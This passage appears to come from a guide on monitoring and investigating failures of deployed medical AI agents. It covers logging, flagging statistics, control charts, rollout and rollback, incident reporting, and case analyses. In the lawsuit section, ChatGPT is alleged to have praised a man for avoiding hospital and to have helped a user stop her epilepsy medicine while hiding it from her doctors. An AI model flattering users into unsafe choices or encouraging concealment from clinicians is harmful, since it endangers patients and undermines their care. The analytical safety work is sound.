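A developer can change the agent by moving to a new model, editing the instructions or replacing a source. The model's supplier can also update the model without the developer noticing. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* advises medical laboratories to distinguish suppliers' updates from changes in their own work, because the two may need different checks.

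The advice can also get worse when the agent has not changed, because a guideline changes, a new disease appears or different people start using the service. Scientific American reports one researcher's view that several hospital algorithms performed worse during the pandemic. Those were older predictive models, which tend to fail when patients stop resembling those in the training data. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that monitoring that assumes this kind of failure does not suit language models. It recommends tracking abilities that many products share, such as summarising, so that a weakness found in one product prompts a check of the others.

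A change that looks purely administrative can affect what an agent finds, so a team should test it as carefully as a new model. Scout, a tool at Duke University's hospitals, searches a patient's record and answers clinicians' questions with citations. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* that Duke phased out searches of the whole record between May and July 2026 and offered a two-year window instead. Nearly a third of tasks in May had used the whole record. Shorter windows cost much less, but a two-year search could miss an old operation that recent notes do not mention.

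### What to log within privacy limits

For each conversation, the team should log the messages, the sources and tools the agent used, any safeguards triggered, any errors, and the version of each component. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends storing such records with matching timestamps so that researchers can reconstruct what the system did. Duke's security reviewers also wanted logs that others could verify, so the developers sent copies of prompts and responses to a separate protected store.

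Users should know about the logging before they start. Scout's users acknowledge that Duke logs their use for safety monitoring. The team can remove names, keep contact details in a separate file, restrict who can read the text, and delete it after a fixed period unless it needs the text for an investigation.

Some kinds of monitoring are impossible if an agent keeps no link to its users. jAImes is a public chatbot in Germany that answers questions about Parkinson's disease and collects no names or contact details. Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, found that one user expressed suicidal thoughts soon after a diagnosis and the chatbot gave them no crisis contacts. Nobody could follow up because the user was anonymous. The team reconsidered anonymity afterwards but kept it, partly because people disclose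 stigmatised problems more readily when they are anonymous. That is reasonable for an information service, but an agent that tells people whether to go to hospital has a stronger reason to ask for optional contact details.

### Random samples and automatic flags

Clinicians can't read 100,000 conversations a month, so software has to pick out the ones that look risky. Clinicians also need to read a random sample, because the software will miss some errors.

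Lange and colleagues used a language model separate from jAImes to rate all 2,035 conversations from the service's first 129 days. The model flagged 212 of them. Reviewers looked at these and at conversations with negative feedback, and sent 45 to two neurologists, who confirmed five critical events. Three of the five involved explicit suicidal thoughts. The neurologists then read 100 conversations chosen at random from the 1,803 that the model had rated "good", and found critical errors in four, all concerning medicines. In one, jAImes recommended an inappropriate drug for Parkinson's dementia, and in another it confused two medicines.

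If 4% of all the "good" conversations had such errors, that would be about 72 conversations (95% interval 29 to 177). Lange and colleagues warn against adding the two counts, because the reviewers selected the conversations differently. Even so, reading 100 random conversations revealed almost as many critical events as screening all 2,035. The monthly share of "good" ratings had stayed between 86% and 90%, but this offered little reassurance because the rating missed errors about medicines.

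#### Estimating the true number from the flags

Suppose that the example service's software flags conversations in which a user may be in danger. Its sensitivity is 90%, its specificity is 99%, and it flags 1,400 of the month's 100,000 conversations. If R conversations are truly risky, the software flags 90% of them and 1% of the rest:

0.90R + 0.01(100,000 − R) = 1,400.

Solving this gives R = 400 / 0.89, or about 450 risky conversations. The software flags about 405 of these and misses about 45. The other 995 of its 1,400 flags are false alarms, so about 29% of the flags are right.

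The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If it is 98.8% instead of 99%, R falls to about 225. At 98.6%, false alarms would account for all 1,400 flags. When Stamatis and colleagues tested the model that flags Ash's conversations on 600 random conversations, its specificity was 99.2%, with an interval from 98.1% to 99.7%. In 100,000 conversations, that interval corresponds to between about 300 and 1,900 false alarms, so a sample of 600 is too small for this calculation.

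A safer method is to have clinicians read a random 300 of the 1,400 flags. If 87 are correct, the month has about 405 true flags, with an interval from roughly 340 to 470. Dividing by the sensitivity again gives an estimate of 450 risky conversations. The remaining weak point is the sensitivity, which is hard to check because only about one in 2,200 unflagged conversations is risky, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

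Clinicians can look for misses among conversations that the software almost flagged. Stamatis and colleagues ran their flagging model four times on each conversation. In September 2025 they followed up even the 318 conversations flagged only once or twice, and found no user at risk among them who had gone without crisis resources. Following up conversations with so few flags produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so in December the researchers required at least three flags. The number followed up fell from 576 to 224 per 10,000 conversations, mostly because of the stricter rule. Under that rule, September's number would have been 258.

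#### Why flags don't reveal omissions

Flagging software mainly detects problems in what was said, so it can miss a question the agent failed to ask. For example, a man with chest pressure asks what to take for indigestion, and the agent gives sensible advice about antacids without asking whether the pain has spread. Nothing in the conversation looks dangerous, so the software may not flag it. If it doesn't, reviewers won't find the mistake by reading more flagged conversations. A flagging model could check for missing questions, but it may overlook the same ones as the agent.

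Clinicians reviewing the random sample should read the user's first message alone and write down what they would ask and advise before reading the rest. They can then find what the agent omitted without being guided by its reply. This method won't reveal a fact that the user never mentioned and no clinician thought to ask about, so the team also needs to find out what happened to the user afterwards.

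### Complaints, follow-up and care records

Few users report mistakes. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) report in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that only about 5% of users give feedback on ChatEHR, a tool Stanford clinicians use to ask questions about a patient's record. Patients are less likely than clinicians to recognise bad advice, and those it harmed most may be dead or too ill to complain. If an agent harms 45 people in a month and each has a 1 in 20 chance of complaining, there is about a 10% chance that nobody complains.

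Positive feedback from users is weak evidence too. In one of the three Ash conversations without crisis resources, the user left positive feedback saying the urge to self-harm had gone. The conversation may have helped, but the user still needed to know where to get help if the urge came back.

A complaint form should let people report that the agent left something out. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital tool that lets users select omission as a reason for a low rating. Staff sort the reports as they arrive and review them all at a monthly meeting. A consumer service should also accept reports from relatives and doctors, who may be the first to learn what happened.

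The team can message a random sample of users three days after they use the agent, along with everyone who mentioned a warning sign but was advised to stay at home. It can ask what they did, whether they got worse, and what any clinician found. Since people in hospital may not reply, the team should also ask users in advance for permission to check their care records. It can then count deaths and emergency admissions in the week after the agent advised staying at home. Some of these would have happened anyway, so the team should compare similar users of two versions of the agent. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that organisations' separate data systems may limit this kind of monitoring.

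None of this is fast enough for someone in immediate danger. The jAImes team ran its flagging model only after the 129 days had ended, so the team did not repair the crisis response until March 2026. A service that flags conversations as they happen can show crisis contacts immediately and, if the user has agreed, notify someone. OpenAI has added a version of this to ChatGPT. Its *Update on mental health related work* describes letting adult users choose someone to be notified when the user may need support.

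### Separating real deterioration from chance

Suppose that clinicians read 1,000 random conversations a month and normally find errors in 2%. The monthly figure will vary by chance even if the agent does not change. A control chart shows each month's figure against limits that chance would seldom cross. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the normal rate:

0.02 + 3 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) = 0.033.

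The chart therefore raises an alarm above about 3.3%, or at 34 errors. The table shows how well this works for the example service.

| True error rate | Extra conversations with errors each month | Chance of an alarm in any one month |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 0 | less than 0.3% |
| 2.5% | 500 | about 5% |
| 3% | 1,000 | about 25% |
| 4% | 2,000 | about 85% |

If the rate rises to 3%, there is a 42% chance that three months will pass without an alarm, and about 3,000 extra conversations would contain errors in that time. The team can add a rule that also triggers an alarm when the rate is 2.9% or higher in two months out of three. This raises the chance of catching the change within three months from 58% to about 77%, with few extra false alarms.

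A chart of all errors may not reveal the most dangerous change. If the agent starts missing 20% of emergencies instead of 10%, it misses 100 more a month, but the overall error rate rises only from 2.0% to 2.1%. The monthly sample contains about ten emergencies, so the number missed in the sample would typically rise only from one to two. The team therefore needs a separate chart for emergencies, based on a larger sample of conversations in which users mention warning signs.

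Monitoring also requires people to respond to the alarms. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford decides in advance who reviews each measure, when, and what they do if it changes. In the example service, reading 1,000 random conversations and 1,400 flagged ones each month would take 200 hours at five minutes each. At $100 an hour, that would cost $20,000 a month, or 20 cents for each conversation the service handles. Many hospitals would struggle to pay for comparable work across all their tools. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement notes that most health systems do not yet have the staff or funding to monitor AI comprehensively.

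### Change control

Each change should trigger the tests that it could affect.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New underlying model or supplier's update | All the written tests, stress tests and simulated conversations, then a comparison with the old version among real users |
| Edited instructions | Urgency cases, crisis messages, harmless questions that the agent might now refuse, and simulated conversations |
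| New or revised sources | Questions on the affected topics, a sample of other questions, and tests with altered documents |
| New tool or link to patient records | Tests for leaks, planted instructions and outdated records |
| New interface | A user study of what people understand, and a check that crisis messages appear |
| New language or group of users | A user study and supervised use with that group |
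| New guideline or disease | Clinicians correct the expected answers, then the team reruns the affected cases |

The last row applies even if nobody has changed the agent, because an agent that gives outdated advice will score perfectly against an outdated answer key.

Stanford has a test set for each of its automated record-reading tasks and reruns it whenever a supplier updates or retires the model. Suppliers may not announce every update, so a team should also run a fixed set of questions every week. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* tried a panel of forced-choice questions for this purpose. ChatGPT 5.4 gave consistent answers to repeated questions, but the researchers tested it in only one session. They showed that the panel gives a stable baseline but did not show that it can detect an update.

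#### Rolling out a new version

Developers often give a new version to 1% of users first. In the example service, this would produce about 1,000 conversations a month, about ten of them emergencies. That is enough to find crashes and missing crisis banners, but not to judge whether the new version misses more emergencies.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed emergencies from 10% to 20%, the team needs about 200 emergencies with each version. This takes two months if 10% of users are on the new version. Moving half of them to it shortens the test to about 12 days, but exposes five times as many people to any fault in the meantime. One way to limit this exposure is to run the new version silently first, so that both versions write a reply to every opening message but users see only the old version's. Clinicians can then read the cases where the two replies differ on urgency.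 Silent running can't test the rest of the conversation, because the user's next message responds to the old version's reply.

#### Rolling back and suspending the service

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that each update have a named person to approve it and a plan for restoring the previous version. Restoring earlier instructions and sources is easy if the team has kept copies. Restoring a model may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn it, so the team should keep a second model tested and ready. If neither model is usable, the service can show a fixed page with emergency numbers and a nurse line.

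The pathology review also recommends separate thresholds for warning and stopping. A study can stop whenever the agent tells someone with a clear emergency to stay at home, but a large service following that rule would have to stop almost immediately. The service can instead suspend the agent if the rate of missed emergencies passes a fixed limit, or if a newly discovered dangerous reply recurs when testers repeat the conversation.

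Suspending the service also has a drawback. In the invented safety case, the agent prevents about 100 poor decisions a month, so closing the whole service for a week would lead to about 25 more poor decisions. If the fault affects only advice about headaches, the team can send people with headaches to a nurse and leave the rest of the service running.

### What developers and hospitals have published

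The best-known figures from a developer are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Possible signs in ChatGPT conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, any suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

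The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the first two rows at about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The figures are more than a year old, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. OpenAI did not report the sensitivity or specificity of its detection system. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 and OpenAI did not correct for this, about two-thirds of the 1.2 million would be false alarms.

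OpenAI estimated that a model update had cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not publish the starting rate in ordinary use. A 65% cut would reduce a starting rate of 10% to 3.5%, or a starting rate of 1% to 0.35%. Outsiders need the actual rate to judge how many people remained at risk.

Shah and colleagues at Stanford analysed a 10% sample of ChatEHR conversations from September to December 2025, which contained 719 patient-record summaries. An automated check found an average of 0.73 claims per summary that the record did not support and 1.60 that contradicted it. In a pilot in July, the averages were 0.74 and 1.75, so these error rates did not rise as use grew. Half of the later summaries had at most one such error, so some of the others had many. The check examined only the claims in each summary, so a summary that left out a cancer diagnosis could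 still have had a perfect score.

Duke's published monitoring data mostly cover use. Between September 2025 and August 2026, 2,635 people gave Scout 80,465 tasks. When Duke opened it to most of its clinicians in July, new users rose from about three a day to 61, and the number of active users quadrupled within two weeks. A review schedule that was adequate in June could easily have been too slow by the end of July. Yeh and colleagues did not measure accuracy again after this expansion. In Duke's earlier trial, reviewers found no fabricated content in 187 of Scout's claims, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as 1.6%. At that rate, the 80,465 tasks would have produced almost 1,300 fabricated claims even if each task had produced only one claim.

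Monitoring of mental health chatbots is often less thorough. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of published studies, found only two that reported a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none that defined the term. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, researchers read transcripts twice a week but did not measure how many risky conversations the chatbot's detection system missed.

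### Duties to report incidents

Makers of medical devices must report serious harm. In the United States, they generally have 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. The EU usually allows 15 days, but only 10 after a death and 2 for a serious threat to public health. Great Britain has had similar deadlines since June 2025.

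These duties depend on someone connecting the harm to the device. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers adverse-event reports unlikely to be enough for monitoring, because people report so few problems with devices. It suggests that radiologists reread a random sample of the X-rays the software called normal. The same reasoning supports reviewing a random sample of the cases in which an agent advised someone to stay at home.

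Products that are not medical devices fall outside these rules. An external legal assessment concluded that jAImes was neither a medical device nor a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, so its monitoring was voluntary. The device rules therefore did not require anyone to report the case of the suicidal user who received no crisis contacts, which became public because Lange and colleagues published it. The rules probably do not cover general chatbots either.

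Voluntary schemes fill only part of this gap. Taylor (2026) reports in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* that ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, opened its problem-reporting network to clinical AI errors in August 2026. The network is aimed at health care providers, who may never hear about advice that a patient followed at home.

Public databases can also mix test results with injuries. OECD's *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* lists the February study as an AI incident, with injury and death among the types of harm. The study used written cases and harmed nobody. The machine-generated explanation for the label refers to "actual instances of undertriage" as injury or harm to people. Anyone counting incidents should therefore check whether each entry involves a real patient.

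A developer whose agent isn't covered by the medical device rules can still follow their reporting deadlines and publish its reports. Hospitals that buy an agent can require this in the contract, and can also require the developer to tell all its other customers when one customer finds a dangerous fault.

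## Investigating failures and reported harm

When monitoring or a complaint reveals a possible injury, the team has to find out whether the agent gave bad advice, whether the person acted on it, and whether acting on it caused the injury. Each point needs its own evidence, because people can be harmed after good advice and often aren't harmed by bad advice.

### One case, step by step

In this invented case, a 72-year-old woman tells the example service on a Sunday evening that she fell in the kitchen and has a headache. She asks how many paracetamol tablets she can take. The agent gives the right dose and, in the fifth paragraph of its reply, suggests seeing a doctor if the headache gets worse. She goes to bed. The next morning her son finds her confused, and a hospital scan shows bleeding around her brain. She takes apixaban, a blood thinner that makes bleeding after a fall more likely.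 Her son complains two weeks later.

The team starts by saving the full conversation log, anything the agent had stored from earlier conversations, and a working copy of that version of the agent, because routine deletion or an update could destroy them. In this case, the log shows that the link to the woman's medical records had failed, so the agent never received the record of her apixaban.

Next, the team finds out what happened to the patient, using ambulance and hospital records if she or her family consents. The timing of the bleeding matters most. If the scan showed blood that was already a week old, Sunday's fall could not have caused all of the bleeding.

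Clinicians then judge the advice without knowing how the case ended, because knowing about a bad outcome makes earlier decisions look worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney showed this in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991). They gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of 21 cases, in versions identical except for whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. When a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

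To reduce this effect, the team can cut the transcript off before the agent's reply and mix it with 20 similar conversations that ended well. As in routine monitoring, the clinicians write down their own questions and advice before they read the reply. If five of six clinicians would have asked the woman about blood thinners without knowing the outcome, the agent's failure to ask was a real fault.

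#### Classifying the causes

The team can now look for the links in the chain that failed. There is often more than one.

| Cause | What it means | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The agent lacked a fact that would have changed its advice | Yes: it had no list of medicines and did not ask for one |
| Wrong knowledge | The agent stated something false | No: the dose was right |
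| Omission | The agent left out a step that was necessary even on the facts it had | Yes: it did not say that confusion or vomiting after a fall is an emergency |
| Unclear wording | The advice was there, but the user missed or misread it | Possibly: the only warning was in the fifth paragraph |
| Advice ignored | The person understood the advice and did not follow it, as with many of the red alerts in Kenya | No |
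| Safeguard failed | A separate check did not work | Yes: the head-injury warning appears only if the user types "hit my head" |
| No care available | The person tried to follow the advice and could not get care | No |

To see which causes mattered most, the team reruns the conversation many times on the saved version, changing one thing at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Runs that sent her to hospital |
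|---|---|
| Exactly as it happened | 4 of 50 |
| Record link working | 47 of 50 |
| Link broken, but she mentions apixaban | 49 of 50 |
| Link broken, but the agent gets a notice that the records are missing | 44 of 50 |

The first row shows that the reply was typical of the agent under those conditions. The missing medicine list accounts for most of the failure, and a simple notice fixes most of it. Without the reruns, the team might have spent a month training the model on information about head injuries that it already had.

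The team also has to consider what the woman would have done without the agent. Her past behaviour is better evidence of this than her own answer, which may be unreliable because she now knows what happened. If she phoned a nurse line twice last year about minor problems, and its nurses send anyone who falls while taking a blood thinner to hospital, the agent probably delayed her treatment. If she would have gone to bed anyway, the agent missed a chance to help her but did not leave her worse off. The team should fix the fault in either case.

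The repair notifies the agent whenever records fail to load and triggers a head-injury warning after any fall. The team adds the conversation to its permanent tests, along with a similar but harmless case in which a healthy 30-year-old has bumped her head lightly on a cupboard. The team should also search its logs for other people whose records failed to load after a fall, because some of them may still need a scan.

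### The man who replaced salt with bromide

The best-known published case lacks the evidence that the first step is meant to save. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and had consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. For three months he instead ate sodium bromide he had bought online, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*.

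Illingworth (2026) reports in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* that, within a day of arriving at hospital, the man was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors held him under a psychiatric order. He spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre; the normal maximum is 7.3.

Bromide almost certainly made him ill. His level was more than 230 times the upper limit, and his symptoms fit bromism, or bromide poisoning. Bromism is now rare, but it was linked to nearly 10% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century, when bromide was a common sedative, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*. ChatGPT's part is much less certain because the doctors never saw his conversation, so they don't know what he asked, what ChatGPT replied or exactly which version he used.

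They asked ChatGPT themselves what could replace chloride, and the reply included bromide. It mentioned that context matters, but contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, but it can't show that he received the same reply.

The cause of the failure depends on what was said in the lost conversation. Bromide is a reasonable answer to a chemistry question, since it can replace chloride in some cleaning products. If the man asked only about chemistry, ChatGPT didn't know why he wanted a substitute and should have asked. If he said he wanted to eat it, suggesting bromide was a dangerous factual error. If ChatGPT told him not to eat bromide, he ignored good advice.

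No one knows what the patient would have done without ChatGPT. He had studied nutrition at college and had already decided to experiment on himself, so he might have found another risky substitute. He also gave his account in stages. At first he did not report taking any medicines or supplements, according to El.kz's *Case of bromism influenced by use of AI* (2025).

The case also illustrates hindsight bias. His first blood test gave a chloride level of 126, well above the normal range of 98 to 108, because some laboratory machines measure bromide as chloride. Psychiatric Times (2025) points out that his laboratory results did not suggest bromism until his doctors learned what he had been eating, though the high chloride looks like an obvious clue to anyone who knows the diagnosis. Someone reviewing his chat today would also know the diagnosis, which would give them an unfair advantage over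 the agent.

In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots. None repeated the mistake, though he found that their answers to this and other common health questions left things out. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the problem has been fixed. Illingworth had to reconstruct the question, and if he asked each chatbot only once, he could have received four safe answers even with a failure rate of about 50%. A permanent test should include wordings that never mention food. The agent would pass if it asked what the substitute was for or warned against eating it.

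### The lawsuits of 2026

In two of the lawsuits against OpenAI, the plaintiffs have the chatbot conversations, which the doctors in the bromide case did not. But it is harder to show in these lawsuits that the advice caused the injury, because pulmonary embolism and sudden death in epilepsy also happen to people who have never used a chatbot. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

#### A pulmonary embolism in Florida

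Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued in July. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, talked him out of getting medical care. He became dizzy on 4 June 2025 and had to abandon a sermon four days later. An ambulance crew examined him and said he appeared stable. He then spent weeks mostly in a recliner. According to the complaint, ChatGPT diagnosed a nervous system disorder, encouraged him to limit his movement, and suggested his condition would not be serious until he had at least eight to ten more episodes. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". Hours before his emergency, it allegedly told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous". On 13 July, doctors found massive blood clots in both lungs.

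The complaint contains two medical explanations, which could both be partly true. Winters's doctors attributed the embolism to lack of movement, which would mean that following the advice helped cause the clots. They also thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. In that case, he was already ill in June and the harm came from delay. Winters stresses the delay, and FindLaw quotes him as saying that he had serious symptoms of an embolism for six weeks.

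The age of the clots would help to separate them, since older clots can look different from fresh ones on a scan. The ambulance crew's readings from June, especially his oxygen level, would also help. Investigators would have to consider other causes, such as an inherited clotting disorder, and ask whether his dizziness would have kept him in the recliner anyway. Clinicians who don't know about the embolism could read the June symptoms and say whether they would have tested for clots. If most would not have, an earlier visit might not have saved him.

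There is some evidence that the advice changed what he did, because people around him were urging him to see a doctor. But lawyers chose the quoted messages, and the complaint alleges only that ChatGPT failed to direct him to urgent care "in many instances", so the full record may include times when it did. A fair rerun would need that record, the memories ChatGPT had stored about his health and faith, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI has withdrawn from the consumer app.

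The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reports that OpenAI responded to the suit by saying ChatGPT is not a doctor. It describes the suit as reportedly the first to claim that a general chatbot gave harmful medical advice. But a family had alleged in May that ChatGPT recommended the mixture of drugs on which their son overdosed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).

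#### A death from epilepsy in Seattle

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026, and her parents sued in October. 凤凰网's *亚马逊前华人女工程师疑按照ChatGPT指示，自行减少抗癫痫药物后猝死* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the filing and on *The New York Times*, gives the fullest account of the allegations. Wan had to find a new job to stay in the United States and worried that her medicine, lamotrigine, affected her speech. In January she asked ChatGPT about cutting her daily dose from 400 to 300 milligrams before interviews, and it called the idea reasonable. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT then designed a schedule that took her dose to zero within 25 days and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors.

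She expressed worry about the reduction at least 158 times, according to the newspaper's analysis of her chats. ChatGPT sometimes suggested talking to a professional, but in many conversations it did not. Her neurologist said he would not have considered reducing the drug. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said newer models are better at recognising urgent situations.

According to the family's law firm, cited in *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026), the King County medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The firm also says that her blood lamotrigine level was about a fifth of the usual therapeutic minimum. If so, she almost certainly did cut her dose sharply. Pharmacy records and leftover pills could confirm when she cut it.

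Whether the reduction killed her is a separate matter, because people who take their medicine also die this way. Suppose that stopping the drug multiplied her risk of sudden death in those weeks by r. Among many people in her position who stopped and died, the share who would otherwise have survived those weeks is

(r − 1) / r.

The share is 80% if r is 5 and 33% if r is 1.5. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which in this simple calculation means an r above 2. Studies of people who stop similar drugs could provide a rough value for r. The case would be stronger if there were signs of a seizure on the night she died, or evidence that her seizures had increased as the dose fell. During a phone call in early February, she went silent for at least two minutes, possibly because of a seizure.

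Reviewers would still need to show that ChatGPT changed her decision. The first reduction was her own idea, so they should focus on the later steps to zero and on whether she hesitated until a reply reassured her. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. At that rate, 25 days would produce more than 5,000 messages, and reviewers should read all of them, not only the worst. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's safeguards were weaker in Chinese, her first language. Researchers could test this by giving GPT-4o the same messages in Chinese and English.

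#### Iowa's consumer-fraud suit

Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird announced a suit against OpenAI on 14 October. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that the suit accuses the company of violating the state's consumer-fraud law by failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for children. The harms it describes include false medical advice, but the case does not depend on one person's injury. Seven other states have sued or announced plans to.

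A state can often prove consumer fraud by showing that a company misled the public, without showing that this injured a particular person. The most useful evidence would therefore be a comparison of what OpenAI told users about safety with what its own tests had found by then. To show that ChatGPT harmed Iowa's children, the state would need much more, such as medical records and conversations from individual cases, or a comparison with similar children who did not use it. The state's petition cites other families' lawsuits, apparently including the overdose case. Those lawsuits show that people have complained, but citing them adds no evidence that their allegations are true.

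### What single cases can tell us

Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from published cases, because we don't know how many cases went unreported. Suppose the example service learns of one serious injury in a year of 1.2 million conversations. If people report one injury in 20, there were probably about 20 injuries, or one per 60,000 conversations, but if they report one in 1,000, there were probably about 1,000, or one per 1,200 conversations.

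Publicity also makes cases harder to count. Journalists and lawyers choose striking cases, and one case can produce dozens of articles. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* gives the wrong year, 2026, for the bromide report, so a careless reader could count one poisoning as two. Selection and repetition also weaken the evidence of benefit from stories of people whom a chatbot sent to hospital just in time.

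A single case may also leave the direction of cause unclear. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient with new psychosis during chatbot use. They note that it is uncertain how often chatbots bring on psychosis and how often they worsen an existing illness.

Case reports are still valuable because they reveal failures that nobody thought to test. Few rubrics would have included a criterion against eating sodium bromide. Once a team knows about the danger, it might search a year of logs, find 40 conversations about replacing chloride, and have clinicians read them all. If two replies were dangerous, the team could calculate a rate for its own service and contact the two people who received them.
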